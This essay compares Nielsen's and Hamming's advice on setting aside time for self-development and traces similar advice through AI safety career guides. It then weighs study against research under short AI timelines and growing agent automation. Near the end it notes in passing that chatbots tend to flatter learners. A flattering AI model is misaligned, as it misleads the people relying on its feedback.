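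Nielsen thinks improving one's surroundings is some of the most valuable work a researcher can do. Hamming says to let somebody else reform the system, because very few people can do both that and first-class science. They disagree less than it seems, since Hamming was thinking mainly of fights with bureaucracy and Nielsen mainly of seminars. Hamming also changed the system when it suited him. When he had to turn away scientists from other areas for lack of computing capacity, he told them to complain to their own vice presidents. The complaints reached his vice president, and Hamming got the capacity.

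They are furthest apart on the rest of life. Hamming had incipient ulcers for most of his years at Bell Labs, and his health improved once he left for a calmer post. He regarded stress as part of the price, and told the audience that they could be nice guys or great scientists. Nielsen drew the opposite lesson from writing his book. Neither could know how things would have gone otherwise. Hamming might have done just as well on fewer hours, and Nielsen's book might have taken five years. But Nielsen was describing eighteen months of working on almost nothing else, and Hamming a somewhat longer working day kept up for years, so each may have been right about himself. (Hamming's wife, who bore some of the cost, might have done the sums differently.)

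### A week's plan

Suppose a physicist with two years left on her contract wants to learn complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are to compute. She has a half-finished paper to get out, and eventually hopes to study which physical systems an ordinary computer can simulate. She sets aside an hour a day, which is the top of Nielsen's range and an eighth of a forty-hour week. The timetable is invented, but most of its parts come from Nielsen or Hamming.

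| Day | What she does with the hour |
|---|---|
| Monday | Writes down how she would tackle the next problem in the paper she is studying, then starts reading |
| Tuesday | Reads slowly, adding questions to Anki |
| Wednesday | Finishes the section and works through an example without looking |
| Thursday | Explains the section to three colleagues, using notes that she keeps |
| Friday | Skims new papers, asks which problems now have a possible attack, and checks the week's record against her goals |

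She spends the rest of the week on the half-finished paper and her other duties, and reviews her cards on the way to work. On Monday she follows Hamming's advice to think before looking up the answer. Her Thursday notes are a modest version of Kolmogorov's lectures. Even if she never solves anything in the subject, they could help the next physicist who wants to learn it. Thursday's hour is also the one she is most likely to keep when she has a deadline, because three people are expecting her. Hamming would probably want her to spend all of Friday afternoon on the larger questions, which would add three or four hours.

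The plan is slower than it looks. If Nielsen's few days on AlphaGo came to about 24 hours, she would need eight weeks to read one paper of that difficulty at three hours a week. Ten would take eighty weeks, leaving less than six months of her contract even if she never took a holiday. The later papers should go faster, but she can't count on it, and she doesn't have Nielsen's experience of learning new fields. She would do better to aim for five, the lower end of his later range, which would take about forty weeks. If possible, the first should help with the half-finished paper, so that some of what she learns is published before she has to apply for her next job.

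## How the idea reached AI safety career advice

The clearest link between Nielsen's essay and AI safety, the field that tries to make powerful AI systems behave safely and as people intend, is the machine-learning researcher John Schulman. In December 2017, after two years at OpenAI, he wrote advice for the company's Fellows programme, and he later put it on his website as *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (Schulman, 2020). He begins by recommending Hamming's talk and Nielsen's essay, and says he will cover similar ground with more attention to the peculiarities of machine learning.

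His last section, "Personal Development", makes an argument very close to Nielsen's. Schulman accepts that people will learn a lot from their projects however they divide their time. But he thinks that once they know enough for their day-to-day work, their knowledge is likely to plateau, because they get comfortable with the methods they already understand. They should therefore regularly set aside time to improve their general knowledge of machine learning, separately from the current project. He doesn't say how much time. (Elsewhere in the guide he suggests spending a day a week on something totally different from one's main project, but admits he has never tried it.)

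Schulman doesn't credit the plateau argument to Nielsen, and someone who had watched a few students might well arrive at it independently. His version is narrower because it is nearly all about knowledge, while Nielsen's idea of self-development includes getting up earlier and starting seminars. Like Nielsen, Schulman relies on his own experience and offers no data.

Schulman recommends that people early in their careers divide their study time about equally between textbooks and papers. A conference paper usually contains one main new idea, and readers often spend longer on its notation than on the idea. A good textbook puts decades of ideas in a sensible order and uses the same notation throughout. Schulman also likes PhD theses, particularly the introductions and conclusions, where an expert surveys the field. The chapters in between are usually papers the student has already published.

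Schulman also tells beginners to spend a lot of time reimplementing ideas from papers, which means writing their own version of an algorithm and comparing its results with the published ones. This gives them feedback that private study usually lacks. If their version scores half of what the paper reports, they know something is wrong. Original research gives less feedback of this kind because there is no published score to compare against, and Schulman warns that one wrong detail can make a good idea look hopeless.

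### From Schulman's guide to safety careers

*List of links for getting into AI safety* includes Schulman's guide among its general tips on AI research. The connection is weak. Whoever added the guide thought it would help newcomers to AI safety, but nobody knows how many of them opened it, read the last section and set aside time for self-development.

Safety career guides that recommend Nielsen's essay directly seem to be few. He appears more readily in general advice on AI research. Jason Wei, in *Practicing AI research*, recommends Hamming, Schulman and Nielsen, and *Meta-Research*, a researcher's online reading list, has both Schulman's guide and Nielsen's essay. (In an essay of April 2025 Nielsen questioned whether alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend, is the right goal at all, so nobody should take his research advice as an endorsement of alignment careers.)

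Some safety advice resembles Nielsen's without naming him. *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (2025, since updated), a list of resources from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, recommends Lewis Hammond's advice on doing a PhD in AI safety. Upskilling is the field's usual word for acquiring the skills to enter it or advance in it. Hammond, who was a PhD student himself when he wrote the advice, tells students not to sacrifice long-term development for short-term rewards. He suggests blocking out perhaps half a day a week for reading or other self-improvement, which is a tenth of a five-day week, the same share that Hamming set aside on Fridays. Hammond adds that good intentions won't be enough, so students should list the skills they lack and think of concrete ways to acquire them, such as working through a textbook with a friend or helping a co-author with an unfamiliar kind of code.

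Other parts of Hammond's advice sound even more like Nielsen. He says that a problem's difficulty isn't necessarily a good sign of its importance, and that students should think about the new areas a problem opens up, the connections it uncovers and the questions it raises, which is nearly Nielsen's own list. Hammond also recommends looking for messes, and balancing hard problems with smaller ones. He says he took most of his advice from other people, mostly without attribution, and copied much of it from someone else's notes. Nielsen's ideas may therefore have reached him through other people, but the similar wording doesn't prove it.

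Schulman's influence on Hammond is easier to see. Schulman distinguishes idea-driven research, in which people read the literature and try to improve on it, from goal-driven research, in which they try to make something work for the first time. Hammond draws the same distinction in almost the same words, and he also prefers goal-driven research.

### The case against studying first

80,000 Hours also refers the same readers to people who warn against studying too much. In *ML safety research advice*, Gabriel Mukobi (2024) recommends taking one or two classes in the fundamentals of machine learning, then doing many manageable projects with talented collaborators or a good mentor. Mukobi says it's easy to keep taking classes, but people tend to learn far more practical skills by doing real research. Mukobi advises even those who replicate a paper to concentrate on its key results and not waste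 time on every experiment.

Richard Ngo's *AGI safety career advice* (2023) is relevant to a physicist who has just read Nielsen. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Ngo says people from physics and mathematics often think they must spend a long time on theoretical foundations, because they don't realise how much shallower deep learning is than the subjects they know. He says they need to be able to code, but first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to start with, and they can pick up the rest as they go.

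If Ngo is right, Nielsen's experience is a poor guide to how much study a newcomer to AI safety needs. A student who wants to work on string theory has little choice but to spend years preparing, but someone who can begin useful experiments after a few weeks gives up much more by doing so.

Ngo also worries about people who want to do "conceptual research" before they have any practical experience. He tells them to assume that such work is useless until they have turned it into code or a theorem. He says their first priority should be finding the best mentor they can, even one outside alignment, because alignment has too few mentors. He also advises them to look for work that gives them fast feedback. This advice supports both starting projects early and taking one's own development seriously. Choosing a job for its mentor, when another would produce a paper sooner, is the sort of thing Nielsen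 recommends.

The most detailed timetable comes from Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a neural network. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Nanda (2025) allows at most a month for learning the basics, by writing code as well as reading. People then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that they work in sprints of one or two weeks, and drop each project at the end of its sprint unless it looks really promising. Nanda says a common mistake among academic types is to read papers for months before writing any code. He thinks they learn more once they have a project, because they can then see what they need to know and why it matters.

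This resembles learning by doing, but it's much less haphazard than the kind Nielsen complained about. After each small project, Nanda wants people to spend at least an hour reviewing what worked, what went wrong and what they would do differently. An hour is an eighth of the working time on a one-day project and a fortieth on a five-day one. After each sprint, they spend another hour or two on the same questions and look through a list of research skills to decide which to practise next. All of this is self-development by Nielsen's definition, and it's done in time reserved for it. It also seems closer to Ericsson's purposeful practice than an afternoon of reading is, because people work on a particular weakness and soon find out whether they have improved.

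Mukobi also recommends exercises that produce nothing for anyone else. One is to read a machine-learning paper, write down what its reviewers probably said, and then look up the actual reviews, which many conferences publish. This is meant to teach people how the field judges research, and eventually to help them judge it better. So although Mukobi objects to taking too many classes, he still wants people to spend time improving their judgement.

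### Different risks at different stages

Much of the disagreement arises because the advice is for people at different stages. Mukobi, Ngo and Nanda mainly address people who have done little or no research and may keep preparing for it indefinitely. The plateau Schulman describes comes later, when someone knows enough to get through an ordinary week of research. Nielsen warned of both dangers, and a beginner who followed his advice carefully would probably start a project fairly soon.

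Schulman and Mukobi still disagree about textbooks. Schulman, who was also writing for newcomers, wanted them to work gradually through a small set of books as well as reimplement papers. He thinks most students are wrong to give up textbooks when they finish their courses. Mukobi would have newcomers move on to projects after a class or two.

There is also some disagreement about gaps in researchers' knowledge. Nanda expects researchers to notice them during a project and go back to fill them. That works when a gap stops an experiment from running, but less well when someone has never heard of the technique that would have suggested a better experiment, because the project goes ahead anyway. Nielsen was more worried about the second kind, as was Schulman when he warned about settling into a comfort zone. Such gaps probably matter little in someone's first six months but a great deal in their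 sixth year, when a habit of learning only what the project needs may be hard to break.

Adam Gleave argues for a longer apprenticeship in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*. He considers a PhD a strong way to get very good at developing and evaluating research ideas. People need those skills to lead safety research, and he thinks the field is short of leaders. He believes the usual alternatives, independent research and engineering jobs, are much worse at teaching them. Since a PhD in machine learning consists largely of projects, his argument supports years of well-supervised practice more than years of reading.

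### Shorter timelines

AI timelines are forecasts of how soon AI will reach some level of ability, such as doing research as well as people can. They matter here because study takes time to become useful, and short timelines may not leave enough of it. With the invented figures used earlier, a researcher who gave up a tenth of the week to study took a little over four years to catch up. A researcher who expects AI to take over their work in three years would therefore do better to finish their current paper than to spend the time studying.

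The calculation is simpler for a beginner who studies full time before starting research. Suppose they have *T* months in which their research can still be useful, and they spend the first *m* studying. To match a colleague who started at once, they must be more productive by a fraction of *m*/(*T* − *m*) throughout the remaining months. The table gives examples, with the required gain rounded to the nearest per cent.

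| Months of study first | Two years in all | Five years in all | Ten years in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 6 | 33% | 11% | 5% |
| 12 | 100% | 25% | 11% |

Nanda's month is worth spending in every column, since someone who can't yet run an experiment will surely gain more than 4% from learning how. Spending six months is risky if only two years remain, especially as the colleague will be learning from projects in the meantime and the gain has to come on top of that. A five-year PhD would use up all the time in the middle column, unless the work done during it was useful. Ngo draws roughly this conclusion, saying that PhDs are long enough, and timelines short enough, that students should make sure their mentor would be keen to supervise something relevant to alignment.

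Nobody knows how many years they will have, though. Someone who skips six months of study because they expect to have two years, and then works for ten, gains six months of work but misses whatever the study would have added to the other nine and a half years.

### What to learn when agents can do the work

Automation also changes which skills are worth learning. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's AI agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI (2026), in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers*, reports that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% over the same months. The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the improvement may have come from researchers learning what to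 delegate.

Nanda's shortest projects take about four to eight hours. An agent can sometimes produce similar results unaided, so the results of these projects are becoming less valuable. A beginner can still learn from doing one, provided the agent doesn't do all the thinking.

Advice about coding has gone out of date quickly. In 2023 Ngo called coding skill a much more important prerequisite than mathematics. A year later Mukobi expected machine-learning engineering skills to matter less as AI got better at writing code. Mukobi had a friend who got into the 2023 round of MATS, a mentoring programme for safety researchers, without having studied computer science. The friend had GPT-4 write most of the code for the experiments and did very well. *PhD Resources*, a guide for doctoral students in the age of AI agents, now tells them not to "optimise for obsolete gaps", such as small gains on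 benchmarks.

The agents' abilities are still uneven, however. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a model after training). Someone who can write that kind of code is still useful. But the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so it would be risky to spend two years learning a skill just because agents lacked it last autumn.

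Judgement looks like a better investment. The Rundown AI reports that the researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement, and that when they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, they credited those ideas to people. That favours developing research taste, and it favours the problem-creator over the problem-solver. But the researchers also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

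Taste, the skill that agents seem to lack most, is also one of the slowest to learn. Nanda tells beginners to more or less ignore it at first, because it can take a long time to find out whether a problem was a good choice, and recommends borrowing a mentor's judgement in the meantime. People with short timelines may not have long to use taste once they acquire it. Exercises such as predicting reviews could speed up the learning, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

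Researchers also need to know enough to check what the agents produce. OpenAI released a set of AI-generated mathematical results in October 2026. The next day it revised fourteen of the manuscripts and withdrew three others, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Mathematicians can write proofs in a formal language so that a computer can do some of this checking, but interpretability experiments have no equivalent. Mukobi thought a grounding in deep learning would remain useful for deciding which experiments to run, even after AI took over much of the coding. It should also help people notice when an agent has run the wrong experiment.

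AI can make studying easier. Nanda suggests giving a chatbot a good review article, explaining a technique to it, and asking for criticism until the explanation is right. Chatbots tend to flatter, so he recommends pretending that somebody else wrote the explanation. A learner without a teacher can get quick feedback this way, though the chatbot will sometimes be wrong.

AI may also free some time. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. Nielsen's hour a day would take up five of those hours, so a scientist who really saves that much could study without doing less research than before. But the scientists in the survey mostly put the time into more research, and anyone who spent it on a textbook would still fall behind them at first.
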